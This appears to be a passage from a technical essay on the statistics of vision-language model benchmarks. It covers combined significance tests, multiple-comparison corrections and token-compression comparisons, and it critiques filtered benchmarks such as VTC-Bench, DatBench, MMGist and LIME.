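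*Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki and Ozawa, 2025) ranked 27 models of roughly one to ten billion parameters on 26 tests, including MMBench and GQA but not MME or POPE. MMBench ranked the models in much the same order as the average of all the tests. GQA's correlation with that average was particularly low, which Suzuki and Ozawa attribute to its focus on compositional questions and to biases in the test. If a model wins on MMBench, a win on GQA may therefore add more evidence that it is better than a win on another general test would. But GQA's exact-match scoring could also lower the correlation.

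Tests in larger collections overlap a lot. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) sorted 43 tests, including MME, MMBench and GQA, into 18 categories. Five underlying components accounted for at least 95% of the variation in 30 models' scores across those categories. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two factors gave the best predictions of missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 tests.

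These results are little help in interpreting gaps of one or two points. Most of the variation comes from large differences between strong and weak models, and a small difference between two compression methods could lie entirely in the remaining 5%. Models with similar scores can change places even when the rank correlation is very high. Zhang and colleagues treat two rankings as nearly identical if their correlation is above 0.95, but with 50 models, a correlation of exactly 0.95 means that a typical model's two ranks differ by four or five places. They conclude by this standard that at least half the questions in most tests are redundant, which may be right for a rough ranking but not for separating models with similar scores.

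### Adding up the sizes of the gains

The sign test treats a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of three points. A better approach is to divide each lead by its standard error, add up the results and divide the sum by the square root of the number of tests. The table shows this calculation for method B, again assuming that the two methods' results differ on 10% of the questions.

| Test | B's lead | Standard error | Lead in standard errors (*z*) |
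|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 0.4 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| POPE, one split | 0.6 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| MMBench dev | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| MME perception | 15 | 27 | 0.6 |

The combined *z* is 3.9/√4, or 1.96, which just reaches the usual threshold for significance. None of the four leads is significant alone, so small gains can add up to a significant result.

The result depends on both kinds of independence. If paired differences on GQA questions about the same image are correlated at 0.05, the combined *z* falls to 1.7. If the errors on the four tests are also correlated with one another at 0.5, it falls to about 1.1.

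### The best of ten methods

A results table usually compares more than two methods, and the best score in each column is partly due to luck. Suppose ten methods are equally good and each score has an independent chance error with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest of the ten scores will be, on average, about 0.8 points above the methods' true level.

If ten equally good methods are compared on nine independent tests, there is a 48% chance that some method will have the best score on at least three. A paper could truthfully say that this method leads on more tests than any other, or ties for the most.

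Ten methods also form 45 pairs. Researchers who test each pair at the usual 5% level should expect about two false differences on each benchmark. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. A new method compared with nine older ones then needs a *z* of 2.77 instead of 1.96. On one POPE split, if two methods disagree on 10% of the questions, the required lead rises from 1.1 to 1.6 points, or to 1.9 points when all 45 pairs are compared. The Holm correction gives the same protection but is somewhat less strict. It applies the full correction to the smallest *p*-value and a slightly weaker one to each *p*-value after that, stopping at the first that fails.

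### A mixed model for several models

Correcting pair by pair is not the only option. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's paired and clustered comparisons to any number of models. The approach describes every result with one equation:

score = overall average + model effect + cluster effect + question effect + remaining error

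The researcher wants to estimate the model effects. The cluster effect accounts for what related questions have in common, such as those on one subject, and the question effect accounts for how hard each question is for all models. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it treats the AI models as a fixed list and the clusters and questions as random draws.

Researchers can first run one overall test of whether any of the models differ, and compare pairs only if it finds a difference. In a simulation with four equally good models and 400 questions, testing all six pairs without correction produced at least one false difference in 19.2% of runs. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%, and the overall test found a false difference in 5.2% of runs.

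Mandujano Reyes then compared six small language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a text-only test. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%.

| Procedure | Pairs that differ significantly, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Paired tests without correction | 5 |
| Paired tests with Bonferroni or Holm correction | 3 |
| Mixed model with correction | 2 |

In the last disagreement, the pair's *p*-value was 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033. Based on the reported standard error, two models' scores had to be about 2.5 points apart to differ significantly without correction, and about 3.8 points apart with it.

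The standard error also depends on which effects the equation includes. Mandujano Reyes at first included an effect for each subject but not for each question, and the standard error of a difference was 1.57 points. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the paired value of 1.28, because the model could then account for questions that were hard for everyone.

Researchers could apply this approach to several image tests by treating each test as a cluster. But the equation assumes that a model's advantage is the same in every cluster. A compression method might help on GQA and hurt on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, so the equation would need another term that lets each method's advantage vary by test. Without that term, the analysis could precisely estimate an average gain that hardly any of the tests show.

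### Averages over different scales

Many papers summarize their results in one average, which MME can dominate because its scale is much larger than those of the other tests. In the invented example, averaging the raw scores gives method B a lead of 4.2 points, 89% of which comes from MME. *PEAR* avoids this by expressing MME scores as a percentage of 2,800 points, while *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) divides a 2,000-point MME score by 20. Dividing by 20 reduces method B's average lead to 0.64 points.

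Rescaling gives the four tests equal weight even though they are not equally reliable. Under the same assumptions, MME contributes about 60% of the chance variance in the average. The average lead has a *z* of 1.5, compared with 1.96 when each lead is first divided by its own standard error.

One unusual score can also decide an average. Peng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?*, used VLMEvalKit to test compression methods on several models. When LLaVA-1.5-7B kept a third of its visual tokens, random deletion averaged 52.3 over seven tests and the DivPrune method averaged 49.0. DivPrune scored only 12.3 on MMBench-CN, the Chinese version of MMBench, against 41.6 for random deletion, though it was slightly ahead on the English version. Without MMBench-CN, DivPrune has the higher average, 55.1 to 54.1.

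DivPrune's lower score on the Chinese questions is more likely due to replies that no longer fit the expected format than to a loss of visual ability, which would probably not appear only in Chinese. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Peng and colleagues' conclusion that random deletion is a surprisingly strong baseline depends partly on that one test. With InternVL3-8B, DivPrune beat both versions of random deletion at the same level of compression.

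Averages can also hide arithmetic errors. Peng and colleagues report an average of 70.02 for the uncompressed InternVL3-8B, but the nine scores beside it average 72.24. A method called G-Prune, with 70.43, therefore appears to improve on the uncompressed model when it is 1.8 points worse.

The choice of weights matters even without such errors. When Sha and Zhao gave random weights to the six tests of a text-model leaderboard, the top model changed 38% of the time. They estimate that the six tests act like about 1.7 independent ones, so equal weights count some abilities more than once. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found a similar overlap among 12 tests, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.86 in two pairs. An average over all 12 gives extra weight to whatever those pairs measure.

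### Shrinking the image instead

The argument that small gains on several tests add up matters most for visual token compression. Liao and colleagues compared four compression methods against shrinking the image before it reaches the model. FastV drops tokens that receive little attention, and DART drops near-duplicates. VisionZip and PruMerge+ select and merge tokens from the vision encoder.

All of them ran on Qwen2-VL-7B at five compression levels and on eight tests: the four discussed here plus MMBench-CN, MMStar, OCRBench (reading text in images) and ChartQA. Halving an image's width and height removes three quarters of its tokens, so Liao and colleagues could match the compression levels exactly. The table shows what share of the uncompressed model's score remained on average.

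| Tokens removed | Width and height of the shrunken image | Shrinking | Four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1/2 | 91.0% | 82.7–84.9% |
| 88.89% | 1/3 | 77.6% | 70.2–72.5% |
| 93.75% | 1/4 | 71.0% | 59.5–63.2% |
| 96% | 1/5 | 66.4% | 52.1–58.3% |
| 99% | 1/10 | 55.4% | 37.4–47.3% |

At 93.75% compression, shrinking scored 66.4 on MMBench. The paper describes DART as the best of the other methods, but in its results table FastV scored higher than DART, 57.1 to 53.4. Shrinking's relative advantage over FastV is 16%, not the 24% given in the text.

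At 75% compression, shrinking the image beat both FastV and DART on all eight tests. If the tests were independent, a one-sided sign test would give p = 0.004 for each comparison. Anyone who accepts wins on every test as proof that a new method is better should also accept that shrinking the image is better than FastV and DART at this compression level.

Liao and colleagues' OCRBench results do not fit well with their explanation that many questions do not need fine detail. Reading text should require such detail, yet shrinking scored 64.9 on OCRBench at 75% compression, against 33.9 to 52.5 for the four methods. Without OCRBench, shrinking's average lead over VisionZip falls from 6.1 to 2.9 points.

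Software may be part of the reason. Liao and colleagues ran shrinking and DART with DART's own code, and the other three methods with a separate toolkit. DART beat those three on OCRBench at every level. Software can't be the whole reason, since shrinking also beat DART by a wide margin with the same code, but the comparison with the other three is less controlled than it looks. All the results come from single runs.

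Which of the four methods is best also depends on the test. At 75% compression, the order on POPE from best to worst is PruMerge+, VisionZip, DART, FastV, and the order on MME is exactly the reverse. Four methods are too few for a reliable correlation, but the reversal shows why correlations between tests measured across many models may not hold across methods. If a new method beat all four on both POPE and MME, the two wins would be less redundant than the general agreement between tests suggests.

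### One row with error bars

The POPE and MME scores at 75% compression show how much of such a table a reader can trust.

| | POPE | MME |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 86.2 | 2,259 |
| PruMerge+ | 87.2 | 2,044 |
| VisionZip | 87.1 | 2,062 |
| DART | 84.7 | 2,066 |
| FastV | 84.5 | 2,083 |

On POPE, the 0.1-point gap between PruMerge+ and VisionZip is far too small to separate them. PruMerge+ leads shrinking by one point, and VisionZip leads it by 0.9. If the score covers all three splits and the two methods being compared disagree on 10% of the questions, a lead must be about 0.9 points to be significant, after allowing for the yes-questions that the splits share. The PruMerge+ lead would then be just significant, and the VisionZip lead would be borderline.

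Neither lead would be statistically significant after correcting for the ten possible pairs, which raises the threshold to 1.3 points. In Li and colleagues' compression test, 16.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. If the methods differed on the same share of questions, the threshold would be 1.2 points even without the correction.

On MME, the four compression methods score within 39 points of each other. This is below the threshold for significance in a paired comparison, calculated earlier as about 71 points, so their order could easily be chance. Shrinking scores 176 points higher than the best of the four, which is significant even in an unpaired comparison.

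### Where shrinking fails

On ChartQA, shrinking the image often does worse than the compression methods. At 93.75% compression it scored 12.7, against 30.0 for PruMerge+, 28.0 for VisionZip, 20.6 for FastV and 19.2 for DART. Small labels and numbers disappear when the whole image shrinks, while a method that selects tokens can keep some of them. For a reader who cares about charts, these large gaps matter more than an average over eight tests.

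Shrinking images also saves tokens only in models that accept images of any size. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to the same dimensions, so a smaller picture still produces 576 visual tokens. Liao and colleagues chose Qwen2-VL for this reason, so their results do not show how the four methods compare with shrinking on LLaVA-1.5, the model that most compression papers use. Deleting tokens at random, as Peng and colleagues did, is a simple baseline that works on both kinds of model.

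### Is VTC-Bench fair to shrinking?

Liao and colleagues built VTC-Bench, which selects harder questions from existing tests by shrinking their images. They first discard every question that the uncompressed Qwen2-VL gets wrong, then ask it the remaining questions with shrunken images. The questions it now gets wrong count as difficult, and the rest count as simple. VTC-Bench scores compression methods on the difficult questions.

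At 75% compression, the four methods averaged 50% to 54% on the difficult questions and 85% to 87% on the simple ones. Shrinking scores zero on the difficult questions because they are defined as the ones it failed. Liao and colleagues still conclude that truly challenging questions require advanced methods.

That conclusion does not follow from these scores. Suppose that the uncompressed model answers 1,000 questions correctly, and that shrinking and method M then do as follows:

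| | M right | M wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking right | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Shrinking wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

On the 100 questions that shrinking failed, M scores 50% and shrinking scores zero. On the 150 that M failed, shrinking scores 67% and M scores zero. Each method looks useless on questions chosen because it failed them, although shrinking is better overall. For the same reason, almost any method would beat shrinking on VTC-Bench, even one that was only slightly different and no better.

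VTC-Bench is more useful for comparing the other methods with each other, but here too it shows only part of the result. Liao and colleagues point out that at 96% compression, VisionZip's lead over FastV on GQA grows from 0.3 points overall to 9.0 on the difficult questions. They regard this as removing noise. But VisionZip trails by 3.6 points on the simple questions (75.6 against 79.2). The small overall gap comes from a real trade-off, so someone choosing between the methods needs the results for both groups of questions.

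There is some evidence that the difficult questions are harder for other models too. Liao and colleagues used Qwen2-VL to select the questions, then tested three of the methods on LLaVA-OneVision-7B. At 75% compression, the methods averaged 61% to 67% on the difficult questions and about 87% on the simple ones.

A fairer test of shrinking would select questions without regard to whether shrinking fails on them. For example, people could mark the questions that depend on small text or small objects, and researchers could then run shrinking and the compression methods on all the marked questions.

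## Filtered and rebuilt tests

VTC-Bench is one of several attempts to build a better test from existing ones. In most of them, researchers first remove items that are faulty or answerable without the image, then keep the remaining items that best separate strong models from weak ones. If this works, a one-point gap on the new test should be stronger evidence of a real difference between models than a one-point gap on POPE or MMBench.

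### How to measure whether an item separates models

An item discriminates well if strong models tend to get it right and weak models tend to get it wrong. For DatBench, released in January 2026, DatologyAI measured this with the point-biserial correlation between a model's result on the item and its overall score:

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀)/*s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *M*₁ is the average overall score of the models that answer the item correctly, *M*₀ is the average for the other models, *s* is the standard deviation of all the overall scores, and *p* is the share of models that answer the item correctly.

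Suppose six models have overall scores of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, so *s* is 17.1. If only the top three answer an item correctly, *M*₁ is 80, *M*₀ is 50, and *r* = 30/17.1 × 0.5 = 0.88.

| Models that answer correctly | *r* |
|---|---|
| 70, 80 and 90 | 0.88 |
| 90 only | 0.65 |
| 50, 60 and 90 | 0.10 |
| All except 90 | −0.65 |
| All six | No value, since nobody is wrong |

A negative value means that weaker models did better, which often points to a wrong reference answer or a shortcut in the text.

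DatologyAI keeps the items with the highest *r*. On its document-reading tests, the top 40% of items accounted for about 90% of the summed discrimination. The sum was highest with about three quarters of the items included, because many of the rest had negative discrimination.

This measure is highest for items that split the models into a strong half and a weak half. In the example, the item that separates 90 from 80 has a lower *r* than the one that separates 70 from 60. When two models have nearly the same overall score, which of them gets an item right barely affects *r*. DatologyAI criticizes rank correlation for a similar weakness. Its 27 models range from about one to ten billion parameters, so even a random subset of items ranks them roughly correctly. Choosing items by *r* does not fully solve that problem for methods A and B, which are much closer together than those models.

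### What the filters remove

DatBench draws on 33 datasets, including MMBench, and sorts them into nine capabilities. The table shows the share of items DatologyAI removed with each filter.

| Capability | Blind-solvable | Faulty or too low in resolution |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 72.1% | 1.0% |
| Charts | 48.0% | 3.5% |
| Mathematics and logic | 47.8% | 5.9% |
| Text in photographs | 43.3% | 2.7% |
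| Counting | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Documents | 40.4% | 5.1% |
| Locating objects | 27.7% | 0.9% |
| Spatial reasoning | 19.0% | 42.1% |
| Diagrams and tables | 16.4% | 4.9% |
| All | 53.9% | 3.0% |

The 72.1% for general questions is probably too high. Nearly all of these items come from VQA-v2, and DatologyAI discarded a VQA-v2 item if any of the 27 models answered it correctly without the image. Many VQA-v2 questions are yes-or-no. If 27 models guess at random on such a question, at least one will almost certainly be right, so the rule removes the question even when its text contains no clue to the answer. For MMBench, the limit was six models. If 27 models guessed independently on a four-option question, more than six would be right about 53% of the time.

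Yuan and colleagues used a more careful rule for MMGist, the June 2026 test they built after auditing 18 older ones. Five models answered each question eight times without the image, and the researchers removed a question if average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. The rule eliminated 40.7% of the 23,250 items. Average accuracy without images was 66.7% on AI2D, a test of science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. Even this rule can remove yes-or-no questions that do require the image. Most of the models that Lan and colleagues tested answered "no" when given only a black image. If all five models did the same, they would correctly answer every question whose answer is no, and the rule would remove those questions.

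Yuan and colleagues then removed items that 12 models, when given the images, answered correctly more than 90% of the time on average. Finally, they removed faulty items. MMGist kept 7,262 items, or 31%. It kept 96.0% of ZeroBench, a very hard visual test, but only 15.7% of MMMU.

*Information Density Principle for MLLM Benchmarks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) rated 19 tests on four properties: difficulty, faulty items, redundancy (whether a model can answer without the image or without the question) and diversity. Three models answered 1,000 items from each test, and five doctoral students then checked the items that the models got wrong or were uncertain about. Multiplying the share of items that were difficult by the share of those difficult items that were faulty gives a rough minimum for the share of faulty items in the whole test, and so for how many a filter should find.

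| Test | Difficult items | Faulty among the difficult | Implied share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 11.9% | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| MME | 20.6% | 52.6% | 10.8% |
| MMBench 1.0 | 15.7% | 57.8% | 9.1% |
| MMBench 1.1 | 17.2% | 30.6% | 5.3% |
| MMStar | 54.6% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| MME-RealWorld | 66.6% | 48.0% | 32.0% |

On POPE and MME, more than half of the items that were difficult for models of the time were faulty. The POPE figure is close to what Neuhaus and Hein's relabeling implies, which makes the other figures more believable. Going by these figures, MME's answer key is no more accurate than POPE's. The two MMBench rows are good evidence that filtering works, because the share of faulty items among the difficult ones fell by almost half after the test's makers cleaned it.

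Li and colleagues warn that very difficult questions are often faulty. That description fits MME-RealWorld but not MMStar, whose items experts chose by hand. The redundancy measure is less convincing. POPE gets the worst rating of the 19 tests because a model without images answered 63% of its questions correctly under five random seeds, but a model that always says no would be right on half of them under any number of seeds.

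### New question formats and new images

DatologyAI also rewrote some multiple-choice questions as open ones and had a language model judge the replies. On AI2D, average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this drop. A model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores 77.5%, so removing the guesses should lower its score by only 7.5 points. The other 30 points or so must come from the loss of hints in the options, from questions that are vague without the options, or from the judge's grading.

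DatologyAI kept MMBench's questions in multiple-choice form, with CircularEval, because many of them don't make clear what kind of answer is expected unless the options are shown. The rebuilt version therefore still has the weakness that Madaan and colleagues found: models can often match the picture to an option without the question.

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) takes the more drastic approach of looking for new images. It searched billions of web images for pictures in which a model reports an object that is not there. The software produced 50 queries for each of 380 objects, retrieved similar real images, and kept those where the model reported the object but a separate object detector did not detect it. Across three models, it found about 950,000 such images in more than 19,000 groups. Some of the confusions would be hard to guess in advance. PaliGemma, for example, reported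 a leopard in pictures of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern.

This work produced DASH-B, a benchmark that covers 70 objects and uses the same kind of question as POPE. For questions whose correct answer is "no", it uses images in which Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL reported an object that wasn't there. Two people checked the labels. In one comparison by Augustin and colleagues, the share of "no" questions answered correctly was about 96% on POPE and 48.6% on DASH-B. Neuhaus and Hein recommend using DASH-B alongside POPE.

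A method that reduces hallucination has far more room to show an improvement on DASH-B than on POPE's random split. But a model's DASH-B score is not an estimate of how often it hallucinates in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for images that cause hallucinations.

### When a wider gap is weaker evidence

Papers that introduce filtered tests usually cite a wider spread of scores as a sign of success. On DatBench's general questions, models score from about 10% to 65%, compared with 65% to 80% on the original tests. Qwen3-VL-8B leads Qwen3-VL-4B by 3.8 points on DatBench, up from 0.1 on the original tests.

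*LIME* (Zhu, Zang and colleagues, 2024) reduced ten tests from about 38,700 items to 9,403. It removed items that most of nine open models could answer, items that language models could answer from the text alone, and some faulty items. Among models with about seven billion parameters, the standard deviation of the overall score rose from 10.8 to 19.0 points.

But smaller tests also have larger sampling error, so the gaps between models have to grow enough to make up for it. The clearest case where they did not is POPE, where LIME kept only 443 of the 9,000 questions. On the full test, Cambrian-34B led LLaVA-1.6-34B by 2.9 points (88.5 against 85.6). If the 9,000 questions are worth about 4,500 independent ones because of the shared yes-questions, that lead has a standard error of 0.71 points in an unpaired comparison, which makes it 4.0 standard errors. On the 443 questions, the lead was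 2.4 points with a standard error of 3.4, or 0.7 standard errors. It would have had to grow to almost 14 points to reach 4.0 standard errors again.

Another problem is that Zhu and colleagues removed every question that at least six of the nine models got right, so most of those models failed on the 443 that were left. Flipping a coin would score 50%, which is better than 20 of the 31 open models in their results. The highest score was 55.1%. Many of the remaining questions may have wrong labels, since people and GPT-4V reviewed only the questions that no model had answered correctly.

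MMGist has a milder version of the same trade-off. Yuan and colleagues report that it separates models 78% better than the original pool, as measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their average). Much of the increase comes from the average, which fell by 20.3 points. The standard deviation, calculated from the published scores of the 27 models, rose only 20%, from about 9.6 to 11.5 points. MMGist also has 69% fewer items, which raises the sampling error of a score by roughly 80%. A typical gap between two models is therefore wider in points but about a third smaller in standard errors.

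A paired comparison counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, so removing questions that both get right cannot strengthen the evidence. If B beats A by one point on 3,000 questions, and researchers reduce the test to 750 by removing only questions that both models get right, the gap grows to four points, but B's lead is still 30 questions.

| Test | Only B right | Only A right | Lead in points | *z* |
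|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 3,000 questions | 120 | 90 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 750, all disagreements kept | 120 | 90 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 750, 60% of the disagreements kept | 72 | 54 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 750, mostly faulty disagreements removed | 80 | 45 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

In the second row, the lead is four times as large, but the strength of the evidence is unchanged. In the third, the lead is more than twice as large but no longer significant. The filter helps only in the last row, because many of A's wins came from bad questions. Filtering can therefore make a small difference easier to detect, but only by removing disagreements unrelated to the models' abilities.

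Filtering can still be worthwhile when it does not improve *z*. It saves computing time, and DatBench runs 13 times faster than its sources on average and up to 50 times faster. More importantly, if the filters work, a model's lead on the remaining questions is more likely to reflect vision. Increasing the number of POPE or GQA questions could not achieve this.

### Items chosen by yesterday's models

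Filtered tests can go out of date quickly, because researchers select the items using the models they have. LIME's version of ScienceQA separated older models well, but it was already nearly out of date when it appeared. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 49.0% on its 300 questions, while five versions of InternVL-2, from two to 40 billion parameters, all scored between 92.3% and 98.3%, which left little room to distinguish newer models. On ChartQA, the largest InternVL-2 scored higher on LIME's supposedly harder questions than on the full test (88.3% against 85.5%).

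DatologyAI calls discrimination "a moving target" and suggests repeating the selection as models improve. It also reserves up to 20% of DatBench for valid questions that none of its 27 models could answer. These questions cannot separate the 27 models but may separate stronger ones later. MMGist leaves more room for higher scores. In the original study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores highest at 66.8, followed by Qwen3.6-Plus at 61.0 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro at 58.2, while GPT-5 scores 51.4. Yuan and colleagues could not test the leading models of late 2026, which may already score higher.

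A filtered test may also not measure what a researcher wants it to. When Yuan and colleagues classified Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes on MMGist, 41.5% were failures of reasoning and 22.8% of visual perception. A compression method that preserves fine detail could be an improvement and still gain little on such a test.

### Does selection favor some models?

Using a model to select test items can raise or lower that model's score. If researchers keep the items a model gets wrong, as in VTC-Bench and DASH-B, the selection itself makes that model's score low. Qwen2-VL's result on the DASH-B images chosen because it got them wrong cannot be compared with the result of a model that was not used to select them.

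The effect should be smaller when many models take part. MMGist allows a rough check because the five models that answered without images also appear in its ranking. Each had some of its correct text-only answers removed, but the five show no consistent penalty. Compared with the original pool, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places and GPT-5-Mini fell two, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed where it was, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose one, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini rose two. Over all 27 models, the rank correlation between the old and new scores is 0.98.

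DatBench depends more on particular model families, since 21 of its 27 models are versions of Qwen or InternVL. An item that suits the stronger models in those families will have a high *r* even if it does little to separate other models. The published scores of 16 of the models give a rank correlation between DatBench and the original tests of 0.97 for documents and 0.90 for general questions. On the general questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B moved from 8.3 points behind its three-billion-parameter version to 3.6 points ahead. The new order is more plausible, but these correlations cannot show that the selection works for other models, because DatBench used the same models to select the items. DatologyAI could test that by selecting items with some families and measuring discrimination on the rest.

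### Comparing with older papers

A score of 60 on DatBench cannot be compared with the MMBench scores in earlier papers, and each new selection of items would again produce scores that can't be compared with earlier ones. If a filter only removes items, a research group can avoid this problem by running the full test once, saving the model's answers, and reporting both the full score and the score on the filtered subset. DatBench's rewritten questions need a separate run.

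To compare methods A and B, the group should also finalize the subset before running either method, and select its questions using models other than the one it is compressing. Otherwise, the selection itself could produce a gap between A and B.
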